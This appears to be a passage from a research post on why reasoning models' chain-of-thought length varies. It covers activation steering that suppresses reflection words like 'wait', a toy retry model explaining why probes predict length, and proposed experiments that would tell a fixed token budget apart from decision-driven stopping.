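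Making words like "wait" and "alternatively" less likely worked almost as well as SEAL's vector. With greedy decoding, the 1.5B model reached 76.6% accuracy using 3,340 tokens. The model partly compensated by using different words to reflect, and SEAL's vector reduced that reflection too. Steering in the opposite direction, away from execution, cut the 7B model's accuracy to 65.0%.

The unsteered chains support the idea that failed attempts add length. As the MATH500 problems got harder, the average length of the 1.5B model's correct answers rose from 1,534 to 3,323 tokens. At the same difficulty, its wrong answers contained many more thoughts than its correct ones, mostly because of extra reflections and changes of approach.

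### Why the length would still be predictable

If length is the sum of decisions during reasoning, it may seem odd that a probe can predict it before the first word. But a probe only has to detect that a problem is likely to cause trouble. Suppose a solution needs several steps, and the model retries each step until an attempt succeeds. On average,

length = steps × tokens per attempt / chance that an attempt succeeds

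| | Steps | Tokens per attempt | Chance of success | Average length | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 4 | 100 | 0.8 | 500 | 112 |
| Hard problem | 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 1,414 |

This model never sets a reasoning length. Yet in an equal mix of the two problems, a probe that detected only whether a problem was easy or hard would reach a correlation of 0.91 with reasoning length, higher than the 0.84 that Sheng and colleagues highlight. Hard problems lead to longer reasoning here because they produce more failures, while the model's estimate of difficulty has no effect on length.

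*How Much Thinking is Enough?* found steady redundancy between attempts in QwQ and Qwen3. This could come from a fixed budget, but also from habitually checking every answer several times.

### Decisions or a budget?

The results of these interventions are hard to reconcile with a strict token budget fixed before the reasoning starts. Removing hesitations made the chains much shorter, whereas a model with a fixed budget of, say, 7,000 tokens should have filled the space with something else. Models also seem to revise their estimates of how much reasoning remains as they write. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) cites a finding by Eisenstadt and colleagues that words like "Wait" and "Hmm" lower the estimate of progress that a probe reads from the activations.

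The prompt might still set a looser kind of budget by determining how much checking is required before the model settles on an answer. Removing hesitations would shorten the reasoning in that case too. To test for such a budget, researchers could cut a chain of reasoning where the model proposes an answer, steer only the prompt tokens' activations towards "harder", have the model reprocess the same partial chain, and measure how likely it is to stop. If stopping becomes less likely, something computed from the prompt is influencing the decision. They should also measure the model's stated confidence, because the steering might lower its confidence in the answer without changing how much checking is required.

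The opposite test would keep the prompt fixed and change the reasoning text. Suppose a model usually writes 5,000 tokens on a problem, and an experimenter inserts a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens near the start. If the model follows a fixed token budget, the chain should still end at about 5,000 tokens. If it continues until it reaches a satisfactory answer, the chain should run to about 6,000.
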